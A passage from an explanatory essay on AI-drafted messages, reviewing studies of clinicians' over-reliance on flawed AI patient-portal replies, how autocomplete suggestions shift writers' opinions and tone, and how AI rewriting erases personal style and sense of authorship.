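A person who rejected every draft would score zero for over-reliance, so researchers also need to count how often people reject good output, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. Accepting a flawed draft also doesn't prove that the AI caused the mistake, since Helen might have made the same one herself. To address this, some researchers ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's advice and count how many switch. This method works better for a diagnosis than for an apology, because someone who has already written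 an apology has little use for an AI draft.

The formula also needs somebody who knows which drafts are flawed. The easiest way to arrange this is to plant the flaws.

### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

Biro and colleagues ran an experiment with doctors on AI-drafted replies to patients, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in April 2025. Many American patients write to their clinics through a portal, a secure website or app, and some clinics now use AI to draft the replies. The team recruited 20 practising primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor went through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them to fictitious patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

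Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flawed drafts. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. A third did not identify urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth responded to a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as if it were a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors each reviewed four flawed AI drafts. They over-relied on the AI about two-thirds of the time, missing the error in the draft. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors. Only five caught a child's ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts.

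Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35 to 45 per cent) sent each flawed draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each flawed draft without correcting the error. They may have softened a greeting or cut a sentence without mentioning the blood clot. Edits therefore don't show that somebody has checked a draft, though researchers often count them because it is easy to do.

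Nineteen of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 18 said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 judged the drafts safe to use. All but one of the doctors had just sent a patient a message containing an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who judged the drafts safe.

Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors checked less carefully because most of the 18 drafts were fine, which "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", as quoted in Medical Economics. The report also lists confirmation bias and functional fixedness, here meaning failing to think of another diagnosis once the draft has offered a plausible one. A doctor who reads "stomach virus" before thinking about the child's symptoms has a harder time diagnosing the child than one who starts with the symptoms.

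The two-thirds figure is rough because it is based on only 20 doctors and four errors. It also gives a misspelt drug name the same weight as a missed emergency. Every doctor worked from drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis while writing their own reply.

### What clinics report

In working clinics, doctors and nurses have not used most of the AI's drafts. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) followed nine clinics in Colorado where OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted replies inside the medical records system. Over about six months it produced 21,323 drafts, and staff used 2,596 of them, or 12 per cent. Hu and colleagues review other live trials. Staff used 20 per cent of drafts in one, and in another use rose from 17.5 to 35.8 per cent after nurses joined. *Utilization of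 Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used 19.4 per cent of drafts.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and concluded that clinicians in live pilots almost always needed to edit the drafts before sending them. In the trial where use began at 17.5 per cent, clinicians sent 2.6 per cent of drafts with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all drafts, about one in seven of the drafts they used went out with little or no editing.

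The Colorado staff were also warier than Biro's volunteers. Of the 43 doctors and other senior clinicians whom English and colleagues surveyed, only 12 agreed that the tool carried minimal risk of giving incorrect information, and five agreed that it rarely needed significant edits. Nurses were much more favourable, perhaps because they handle simpler messages.

The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered. Staff could start from the draft, start from scratch or use their normal reply screen, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Many drafts probably went unused because no reply was needed, or because a doctor typed "yes, that's fine" without looking at the AI's version, rather than because someone checked them carefully and rejected them.

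Doctors don't edit every kind of AI text heavily either. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers a pilot in which software listened to appointments and wrote them up. In the 960 notes with editing data, doctors typically changed 9 per cent of the words, and they left 15 per cent of the notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from about 2 per cent of the words changed to 69 per cent. The doctors had been in the room, so perhaps the notes needed little correction, but the data don't show whether a lightly edited note was accurate or just poorly checked.

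Proper review can greatly reduce errors. *For the record* cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent.

### How much editing a draft needs

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much editing drafts need rather than how much they get. The Dartmouth College team collected about 146,000 patient messages with clinicians' replies from a rural hospital system. They used 144,000 of these conversations to train models and drew three test sets of 100 to 300 messages each from the remaining 2,000.

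For each test message, Seegmiller and colleagues compared an AI draft with a clinician's reply. A model searched the draft for the content of each sentence in the reply. Sentences with no match counted as text the clinician would have to add, and leftover material in the draft counted as text to delete. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model they tested, about 20 per cent of the draft was worth keeping, and the draft covered about 43 per cent of the clinician's reply. They combined the two figures into one score and concluded that such a draft would save about a quarter of the editing.

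That result is less damning than it sounds, because in the same test, using one clinician's reply as the draft for another saved 24 per cent. Two competent people answering the same patient write quite different messages, so most of these edits don't correct errors.

Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 per cent of their replies, while models without special prompting or training did so in 2 per cent of their drafts. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who had persistent nausea while taking medicine for acid reflux. The AI draft suggested a change of diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. A busy reader could easily approve the advice on diet, because the only thing wrong with it is that it comes before the necessary questions.

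Dartmouth's own account, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), presents the result as lost time, but the researchers didn't measure time. No clinician edited these drafts for real patients either, because the hospital system wasn't using such models for live messages.

### Why a simulation and a clinic can disagree

Doctors in Biro's simulation accepted most of the flawed drafts, and clinics leave most drafts unused, but these findings can both be true. Suppose that an AI drafts 1,000 replies, 150 of them flawed, and that doctors use 200 of the 1,000, chosen without regard to quality. Of those 200, 30 will be flawed. If doctors miss the errors in two-thirds of these, 20 flawed replies reach patients. The over-reliance rate is 20 ÷ 30, or 67 per cent, among the flawed drafts that doctors used, as in the simulation. Among all the flawed drafts, it is 20 ÷ 150,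 or 13 per cent. Which rate applies depends on whether a draft that nobody opened counts as "shown".

Live studies that count only uptake and edits can't measure either rate, because nobody has established which drafts were flawed. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, addresses this gap. A doctor reviewed 100 real drafts and found at least one error in 57. The true rate is probably lower, since the team deliberately included many drafts that an automated checker had already flagged. Their 59 error types also cover much more than dangerous mistakes, including messages that are too short.

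The doctors' situation also differed from clinical practice. Biro's volunteers had to deal with all 18 drafts, while a doctor in a clinic can ignore an unpromising one. They had no history with the patients, whereas a family doctor who knows that a child is diabetic might think of ketoacidosis before finishing the message. But the volunteers had no patients waiting, and people who know that researchers will look at their edits may take more care than usual. These differences have opposite effects, and the studies don't show which is larger.

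The low uptake is also partly due to the models available in 2023 and 2024. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing where each reply came from. Drafts from the records company Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need less editing. Stronger models have come out since. As drafts improve, more doctors will presumably use them, and clinics may become more like Biro's simulation, in which most drafts were good and the bad ones went unnoticed.

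### What counts as an error between friends

Problems in a message to a friend can be harder to establish than an error everyone can agree on, such as a reply that mistakes ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

| Kind of error | A line in Helen's draft | What would settle whether it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False detail | "I still remember our chat at Easter" (there wasn't one) | What happened |
| Promise not meant | "I'll come round on Sunday" | What Helen intends to do |
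| Wrong tone | "Grief has no timetable" | How she and Colin talk to each other |
| Feeling not held | "I'm heartbroken" | What Helen feels, as far as she can tell |

The usual definition of over-reliance fits the false detail well, because Helen either spoke to Colin's mother at Easter or didn't. A researcher who knew the facts could plant a false one in a draft and count how many people sent it, as Biro and colleagues did. "Work kept me away" is a harder case because Helen did have a shift. The sentence misleads Colin only by leaving out that she could have swapped shifts, so a fact-checker might pass it.

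Whether a promise in a draft is wrong depends on what the sender intends. English and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. A patient asked where to send her doctor a holiday gift basket, and GPT-4 drafted a reply saying that the doctor could not accept personal gifts. American medical ethics allows gifts in some circumstances, so the decision should have been left to the doctor. A researcher could measure this kind of error by asking people about their intentions before showing them a draft. But reading the draft might change those intentions. Helen might read "I'll come round on Sunday", realise that she ought to, and decide to go, so that a line that was wrong when the AI wrote it would be right by the time she sent it.

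Even in a clinic, tone has no single correct answer. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, Small and colleagues (2024) had 16 primary care doctors rate replies written by AI and by people. When several doctors rated the same reply, they barely agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.11 on information quality, 0.094 on style and 0.012 on whether the draft was usable. Chen and colleagues' automated checker found communication and readability problems in 37 of the 100 drafts, while the doctor found them in 16. Colin and Helen at least have years of shared habits to go by. "Grief has no timetable" is wrong for them if neither has ever spoken like that, though another friend might find it kind.

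The definition becomes hard to apply to feelings, because it assumes that adequate checking gives an answer. Helen may not know whether she is heartbroken as well as guilty, especially once the draft has suggested the word. People also use "heartbroken" loosely in condolences, and Colin may read it loosely too. If nobody, including Helen, can say whether the line is false, nobody can count it among the flawed drafts, and the over-reliance rate can't be calculated without that count.

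Ibrahim and colleagues recognise that the older measures depend on a known right answer, and they propose looking at outcomes instead. Under their scheme, people who rely on the AI have done so appropriately if they get the result they wanted, and have over-relied if they don't. For open-ended matters, researchers might have to wait days or weeks to learn the outcome. This approach makes sense for advice on how to plan a week, but it leads to odd conclusions in Helen's case. If "work kept me away" satisfies Colin, her reliance was appropriate, even though she would have been ashamed of the sentence if she had thought about it. If she meant every word of an honest draft and Colin stayed angry, she over-relied. An apology can be right and still fail, so its success can't be the only test of whether she relied on the AI appropriately.

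### From patients to friends

The mechanism is the main thing that carries over from the clinic. Helen is busy, has seen a lot of good drafts, and can make small changes to a text without noticing what it leaves out. Doctors with years of training miss omissions in the same way, so there is little reason to expect her to avoid it.

The rates for Biro's doctors don't apply directly to Helen. The doctors had to work out what was wrong with a stranger, while Helen already knows about the shift and only needs to remember it, so she would probably catch more false details than they did. But doctors, unlike Helen, have a professional duty to check, and a record of what they sent that somebody may later examine. The two-thirds figure could therefore be too high or too low for her, and we can only guess which.

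Low uptake in clinics is an even poorer guide, because the software there produced a draft whether or not anybody wanted one. Helen asked for hers because she was stuck, and someone who asks for a draft is more likely to use it.

A message to a friend may also need checking in different places from a doctor's message to a patient. In one of the trials that Hu and colleagues review, examples showed doctors keeping the AI's pleasantries and rewriting the substance, which is reasonable when a patient needs the right dose. If Helen does the same, she will correct the day of the funeral, which Colin already knows, and leave "I'm heartbroken" as the AI wrote it.

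## How suggested wording changes what people say

Even if Helen checks every word, suggestions can lead her to send something other than what she would have written alone. Suppose she types to Colin herself, without the chatbot, on a phone that offers to finish her sentences. She gets as far as "I'm sorry I missed Friday, I" and stops to decide whether to mention that she could have swapped her shift. The phone then shows the words "was at work" in grey. She accepts them because they are true, which finishes the sentence before she has decided.

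### Reading instead of thinking

People who write with suggestions on the screen describe much the same experience. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write a short opinion on whether social media is good for society, with an AI autocomplete they had set to favour one side. Right after each session, they replayed it to the writer, pausing at the suggestions to ask what the writer had been thinking.

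In standard theories of writing, writers first recall what they know, then look for words. In this study, the suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, just when people were trying to recall something. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

After reading a suggestion, the writers mostly asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which is a much easier test to pass than whether they would have said it themselves. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Writers then added examples from their own lives, which made the borrowed idea feel like theirs. Even rejected suggestions sometimes influenced the writing. Two participants wrote rebuttals to suggestions they disliked, so they were still writing about a subject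 the AI had raised.

Accepting suggestions saves more effort than time. Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment on the same question. People with suggestions took about 31 per cent of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner than people writing alone, probably because they spent time reading the suggestions.

In those logs, the odds that a topic such as loneliness appeared in the finished piece were four times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it, and still 65 per cent higher when the researchers counted only words people had typed themselves. Part of this difference arises because the AI was continuing the writer's text, so somebody already writing about loneliness would get suggestions about it. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. People whose AI was critical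 of social media gave more space to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone, while those with a favourable AI wrote more about global connections.

### Cheerful replies

One-tap replies give people less to read, but they tend to be cheerful. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes an experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues in which smart replies were significantly more positive than the messages people wrote. Wenker reports that Google's developers thought positive answers might be more common in email and that people often prefer to express negative ones indirectly. Their system sometimes has to force a negative option into the menu. Google's options also came from a fairly small list that people had vetted, so a reply as specific as "I could have swapped my shift" is unlikely to be on it.

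Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, tested how suggested replies affect the two people talking. For the first of two experiments, they recruited 219 pairs of workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked each pair to agree on three ways the site could better handle unfairly rejected work. They chose at random which people got Google's suggested replies, and nobody knew whether their partner had them. The chats lasted about seven minutes, and about 14 per cent of the messages were suggested replies. Having the replies available let people send about 10 per cent more messages a minute.

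Afterwards, participants guessed how often their partner had used smart replies and rated the partner. Those who suspected more use rated their partner as less cooperative, less friendly and more domineering. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). These results don't show that suspicion worsened the ratings, because participants who found their partner curt may then have suspected smart replies.

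Measuring the effect of actual use is harder, because people who choose ready-made replies may differ from people who don't. Hohenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by using the random assignment of access. Suppose that partners with access send a tenth of their messages as smart replies and score 1.5 points higher than partners without access. Since nobody can see who has access, the replies themselves must account for the 1.5 points. At that rate, a partner who sent only smart replies would gain 15 points.

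By this method, actually using suggested replies made partners seem more cooperative and friendlier, the opposite of the pattern for suspected use. Colin might therefore like Helen's messages better when they include suggested replies, but think less of her if he guessed that she had used them. The estimates are imprecise, and the margin of error for cooperation runs from about a fifth of the reported effect to nearly twice it.

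A second experiment only partly supports the obvious explanation, that the replies made the conversation more positive. The researchers gave another 291 pairs either Google's suggested replies, only positive ones ("I can't agree more"), only negative ones ("No you are not") or none. Negative replies made chats more negative than the other two sets did, but Google's replies didn't make chats significantly more positive than having no suggestions. The tone of the messages people typed themselves barely differed between the groups. Mieczkowski and colleagues also found that the positivity of suggested replies didn't carry over into people's own messages.

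People may instead pick up a positive tone from the other person. In Hohenstein and colleagues' first experiment, people whose partners used more smart replies typed more positive messages themselves, perhaps because they were matching their partners' tone.

Newer systems can have a stronger effect on tone. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) put Americans into small group chats about divisive political topics and gave some groups messages suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For one set of groups, they told the model to look for common ground and "use a cooperative tone". The messages that people in these groups typed themselves were more positive than those of people without AI, although the difference was about a third as large as when AI-suggested messages were included. They may have picked up the tone from the suggestions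 or from each other.

In another set of groups, the researchers instructed the model to reinforce each person's stance "even if it is divisive". Both kinds of suggestion were meant to fit the user's stated opinion, so the researchers' instructions determined whether that opinion sounded conciliatory or firm. Across both sets, people sent 96.3 per cent of the suggestions they used without changing them. The discussion rounds lasted only three minutes, which left little time for editing.

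### Suggestions that take a side

Suggestions can also favour an opinion, and people who write with them may come to share it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) showed this with GPT-3, a model several generations old. In the experiment, 1,506 Americans each wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an autocomplete with hidden instructions to argue for one side. Bhat and colleagues later analysed the logs from this experiment.

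Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. The slanted suggestions roughly doubled the odds that a sentence supported the AI's position. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people who had written with the favourable AI said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone.

Haste explains part of the effect on the posts, since the fastest writers were the most affected. But even people who spent four to six minutes on the five required sentences leaned towards the AI's side. Only 30 per cent of people who disagreed with the AI recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, and only 10 per cent of those who agreed with it did.

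Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, so they could only compare groups. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a paper by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, that did ask beforehand. In the second of its two experiments, 1,097 people gave their views weeks before writing about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting rights for felons. Those who wrote with a slanted autocomplete shifted from their earlier answers towards the AI's side, while the control group didn't shift.

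The first experiment, with 1,485 people, was about standardised tests in schools. People who wrote with the slanted autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. Even the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the autocomplete's suggestions moved towards the AI's position.

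Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations but says the experiments can't decide between them. People may adjust their stated view to match what they have just written, or they may infer their view from the text. The AI's arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. If people do infer their views from their own text, Helen could read "I was at work" in her message and begin to remember being at work. But these experiments concerned public issues, and her memory of her own conduct may be harder to change.

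Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Warnings seem to work better when a chatbot argues openly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT tried to change people's minds about economic policy. It was less persuasive when they thought it was biased. People in an argument know which claims come from the other side and can discount them, which is harder to do when an AI is completing their own sentences.

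Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. The half-point shift might fade within weeks, or it might grow if people kept writing with the same slanted tool.

### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

Suggestions can be slanted even if nobody intends it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks off. Some participants wrote alone, and others had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model no instructions about culture, but its most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

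With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. The suggestions changed both what they wrote about and how they wrote, even leading them to describe their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. The AI also made writing more alike within each country, which raises a separate worry that people will lose their individual style.

The Indians relied on the AI more, taking 53 per cent of their text from it, compared with 42 per cent for the Americans. They also changed at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5 per cent of their pieces, compared with 59.4 per cent for the Americans. Agarwal and colleagues take this higher rate of editing as a sign that the suggestions suited the Indians less well, but the difference could be chance, since each figure has a sampling error of more than four points. The experiment was also small, with only 24 Indians writing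 without AI.

In preliminary tests, the model switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. The default therefore probably matters most before the writer has written anything specific. If Helen starts with a blank message, she will get phrases that suit the average bereavement, but if she first types that Colin's mother gave her tea every Thursday, the model can base its suggestions on that detail.

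### When a warmer message is a better one

The best evidence on the tone of whole drafts comes from political writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI wrote another version of each, using the person's paragraph, their bullet points or just a number showing how far they agreed with the proposal. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 per cent of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases.

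About 10,000 readers, who didn't know AI was involved, then gave their impressions of the writers. On a 100-point scale, AI help made the writers seem about 10 points more optimistic, 8 points more confident and 4.5 points friendlier, and nearly 4 points less angry. It also made their opinions seem more extreme, which most writers said they didn't want. These effects were about half as large when the AI had the full paragraph to work from as when it had only the number. In a later game with real money, readers entrusted the AI-assisted writers with about 1.6 pence more out of 20.

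Röttger and colleagues call these differences distortions because they measure them against what each person wrote alone. That is a questionable baseline for an apology. The message Helen typed herself is short because she is ashamed, and Colin might take it as cold. A warmer version could give him a more accurate idea of how she feels. Similarly, of Röttger's writers who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, 52 per cent said it reflected their opinion better. But they said so after reading the AI's version, and the co-writing experiments suggest that AI text can change writers' opinions.

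A fairer test compares what Colin would believe after reading the message with what is true. If Helen has thought about his mother all week, saying so makes the message warmer and more accurate. "You were in my thoughts all day" is false if she spent the shift trying not to think about the funeral. Replacing "I didn't ask" with "work kept me away" is worse, because it would mislead Colin about what happened, even though it would give him a better idea of her sorrow.

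It may be hard to get the warmth without the other changes. When Röttger's team selected AI drafts that made writers seem less extreme, readers also found the drafts less clear and less confident, and fewer writers preferred them.

Making a message calmer can hide just as much. Suppose Helen sends her own blunt version and Colin, furious, types "One shift. Mum fed you for years." He asks an AI to calm it down and gets "I was a bit sad you couldn't make it, but I understand." If his anger would have passed by morning, the softer message may be closer to what he thinks. Otherwise, Helen will wrongly believe he has forgiven her and do nothing more. "It hurt that you didn't even ask" would be calmer than what he typed and still tell her what was wrong.

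## Whether the message still sounds like, and feels like, the sender's own

A draft can be accurate and kind and still not sound like Helen. She writes "could of", never uses a semicolon and ends her texts to Colin with an x. The chatbot's apology has two semicolons and ends "with deepest sympathy".

When people write for themselves, the text usually has their style, feels like theirs and goes out under their name. With AI help, only some of these may be true. Researchers call the style an idiolect, meaning a person's habits of wording, rhythm and punctuation. They call the feeling perceived ownership, and a writer can sign a text without hesitation and still not feel that it is theirs. The table shows some combinations that Helen might end up with.

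| Message | In her style? | Feels like hers? | Sent as hers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She types it herself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She edits a draft until it sounds right to her | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| She sends a full draft after a glance | No | Probably not | Yes |
| An agent imitates her old texts and sends an apology she hasn't seen | Yes | No | Yes |
| She posts a sympathy card with a printed verse | No | No | Only the line she adds by hand |

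### Can a program still tell who wrote it?

Style is the easiest of these to measure. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, used authorship attribution, in which a program learns how each member of a group writes and then guesses which of them wrote a new text. If the program guesses well before an AI rewrites the texts and badly afterwards, the rewriting has removed something that told the writers apart. Malik and Awan call the drop the Idiolect Erasure Rate, or IER:

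IER = accuracy before rewriting − accuracy after rewriting

The main example uses blog posts that 50 people wrote before generative AI. The researchers set aside 200 posts and used others to build a profile of each blogger with LUAR, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its style. Each profile is the average of the numbers for that blogger's posts, and LUAR assigns a new post to the blogger with the closest average. It identified the right blogger for 163 of the 200 posts, or 81.5 per cent.

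Malik and Awan then had an AI rewrite the same 200 posts for clarity and professionalism, and ran LUAR again. This time it got 30 right, or 15 per cent, so the IER is 81.5 − 15 = 66.5 percentage points. Random guessing would get about four right, so the rewritten posts still contained some clues to who wrote them.

| Writing | Chance | LUAR before | LUAR after | IER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs, 50 writers | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% | 66.5 |
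| Work emails, 20 writers | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% | 52.5 |
| News articles, 25 writers | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 1.0 |

The emails came from the energy company Enron, and names in the sign-offs had made some easy to identify. When Malik and Awan removed the names and any quoted text, LUAR's score started at 58 per cent and still fell by 39 points.

The news articles hardly changed by this measure because each journalist covered one subject. If only one of the 25 writes about airlines, a program can identify that journalist's articles however an AI words them. A test based only on function words such as "the" and "of" became much less accurate, which shows that the style of the articles did change.

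Lighter editing removed much less of the writer's style. Malik and Awan also used a simpler program that counts short runs of letters and words. Its score on the blogs fell 38.5 points after a full rewrite, but only 5 after the AI corrected grammar and spelling. An ordinary grammar checker, which doesn't generate new text, lowered LUAR's score by 15 points. Helen therefore loses a little of her style when her phone changes "could of" to "could have", but most of it when she asks for a more professional version.

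Telling the AI to preserve the author's voice recovered little of it. The instruction helped with the features that the simpler program picks up, but LUAR still lost most of its ability to identify the writers. Reading more messages didn't solve the problem either. In a test with 20 of the bloggers, LUAR identified all of them from eight original posts each, but with rewritten posts it levelled off at about half. That is ten times better than chance, so some habits survive a rewrite, but reading more of a person's rewritten messages doesn't reveal the rest.

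The rewriting model in these tests was Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older model small enough to run on a laptop. Malik and Awan found similar losses on the blogs with two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini (58.5 points) and Gemini Flash (60.5), but those are also old now.

Colin's task also differs from LUAR's, which is to choose between 50 strangers. He sees Helen's name at the top of the screen and only has to decide whether the message sounds like her. If it mentions tea on Thursdays, it may sound like her whatever the punctuation, much as a program can recognise a journalist by subject. But he has read her texts for years, and "deepest sympathy" alone might make him doubt that she wrote it. Malik and Awan didn't test human readers, so the IER doesn't measure how often friends notice.

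Malik and Awan also warn of "double erasure", in which a rewritten message is hard to trace to its author and hard to identify as AI-assisted. Colin would then have a text that doesn't sound like Helen and no reliable way to find out why. They offer this as a possibility, based on earlier research showing that paraphrasing can defeat AI-text detectors, and report no detector results of their own.

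### What newer models change

The best evidence on more recent models comes from van Nuenen's *Voice Under Revision* (2026). In March 2026, he had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. Each model rewrote every story three times, with instructions to improve it, to improve it while keeping the author's voice, or simply to rewrite it.

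He then measured 13 features of style. When the instruction was to improve the story, each feature shifted in the same direction in all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31 per cent and words such as "I" and "my" by 9 per cent. Commas rose by two-thirds, and the share of stories with at least one dash went from 26 to 72 per cent. In one story about a breakup, GPT-5.4 changed "We'd been friends since year 9" to "We had been friends since Year 9", and "I'm absolutely broken" to "I am absolutely broken". The facts are the same, but the writer sounds less upset in the second version.

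Asking the models to keep the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller on average. It restored most of the contractions but left most of the first-person words missing. Van Nuenen suggests that such a request may be better at stopping a model from adding flourishes than from removing the writer's habits. His request was a single sentence with no samples of the person's other writing, so a user who pasted in many of their old texts might get better results.

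The choice of model also matters. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less than half as much as Gemini did. A program correctly matched 14.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's improved stories to their originals among the 300, compared with 1.7 per cent of Claude's, 1 per cent of Gemini's and 0.3 per cent expected by chance. This test matches texts to texts rather than to authors, so the figures aren't comparable with the IER.

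Some of the changes go beyond style. The rewritten stories had fewer words such as "because" and more phrases such as "looking back", even when the prompt asked for the author's voice. Suppose Helen writes "I didn't ask for the day off because I hate funerals." A rewrite of the kind van Nuenen describes might be "Looking back, I realise I struggled with the situation." This version loses her voice and omits the reason that Colin most needs to hear.

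### Editing a draft back into your own voice

Helen can also fix the draft herself. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to write the kinds of pieces in which their own style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They wrote some pieces alone from their own notes. For others, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their notes into a draft, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

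Editing made the drafts more like the editor's own writing, as measured by LUAR, and not just more human in general. But the edited drafts were still much closer in style to AI text than to what the same people wrote alone. Each person made different changes, but the AI phrasing they left in was similar, so one person's edited draft resembled other people's edited drafts more than it resembled that person's unaided writing.

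Many of the edits were small. Someone changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" became "an amazing man". Others added clichés of their own, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives". Apparent typing mistakes and odd punctuation brought the drafts closer to people's usual style, so Helen's message might sound more like her if she restored the "could of".

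The participants didn't notice the remaining difference. They rated their edited drafts as representing their style just as well as what they had written alone, and their ratings agreed only weakly with LUAR's measurements (a correlation of 0.24). Baumler and colleagues can't tell whether the participants overlooked traces of the AI or LUAR measures habits nobody cares about, such as how often Helen uses a comma. They also had to compare each edited draft with a different kind of writing by the same person, such as an apology with a set of vows, which may have made the drafts look less like their editors' own writing than they were.

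Afterwards, 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit an AI draft than write alone when style matters. Twenty preferred to write alone, and three would have used the AI's text unchanged. However, they had used invented details, and nobody was going to receive the vows or apologies.

### Owning a text and signing it

Thinking that a text sounds like you is different from feeling that you wrote it. A chatbot could imitate Helen down to the x at the end, and she might still feel that the message was the chatbot's. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) compared people's feelings of authorship with whose name they put on the text. They ran the study in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

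In one study, 30 people each made four postcards to a friend about an imaginary trip to New York and posted them on a website. They wrote one card alone. For the others, GPT-3 supplied a draft in which they could change up to 30 words, a choice of three finished texts, or a single text they couldn't change. They then marked who each text should belong to on a line from "me" to "AI".

People mostly attributed the AI's texts to the AI, and being able to edit or choose made no significant difference. But when asked for the author's name on the website, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI on any of the three kinds of card. Draxler and colleagues use the term "AI ghostwriter effect" for cases where people don't regard the text as theirs but don't credit the AI either.

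A second study, with 96 people, compared an AI with a fictitious human ghostwriter called Sasha. Participants picked one or more authors from a menu that included the AI. Seventy-one credited the AI when they believed it had written the card, and 79 credited the human ghostwriter when they believed Sasha had. The menu probably explains much of the increase from the first study, because it showed people that they could credit an AI. Helen's phone has neither a menu nor a blank box for naming the author. Her name is already on the message, so she would have to add any mention of the chatbot herself.

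One participant's reason was that the AI is "just a tool" for expressing what the writer means. Another thought that friends "would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered". The main question could have been clearer, because it asked whom a text "should" belong to, which is partly about rights. Someone may feel no connection with a text and still think they are entitled to it.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, but research on newer tools also finds that AI help weakens people's sense of ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two kinds of AI assistance lowered perceived ownership by 1.03 and 0.85 points on the study's scale, and personalising the assistance raised it by 0.43 points. Draxler's study found no effect from personalisation when half the participants used a version of GPT-3 trained on their own writing, but with only 15 people in each half, it could easily have missed a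 moderate effect.

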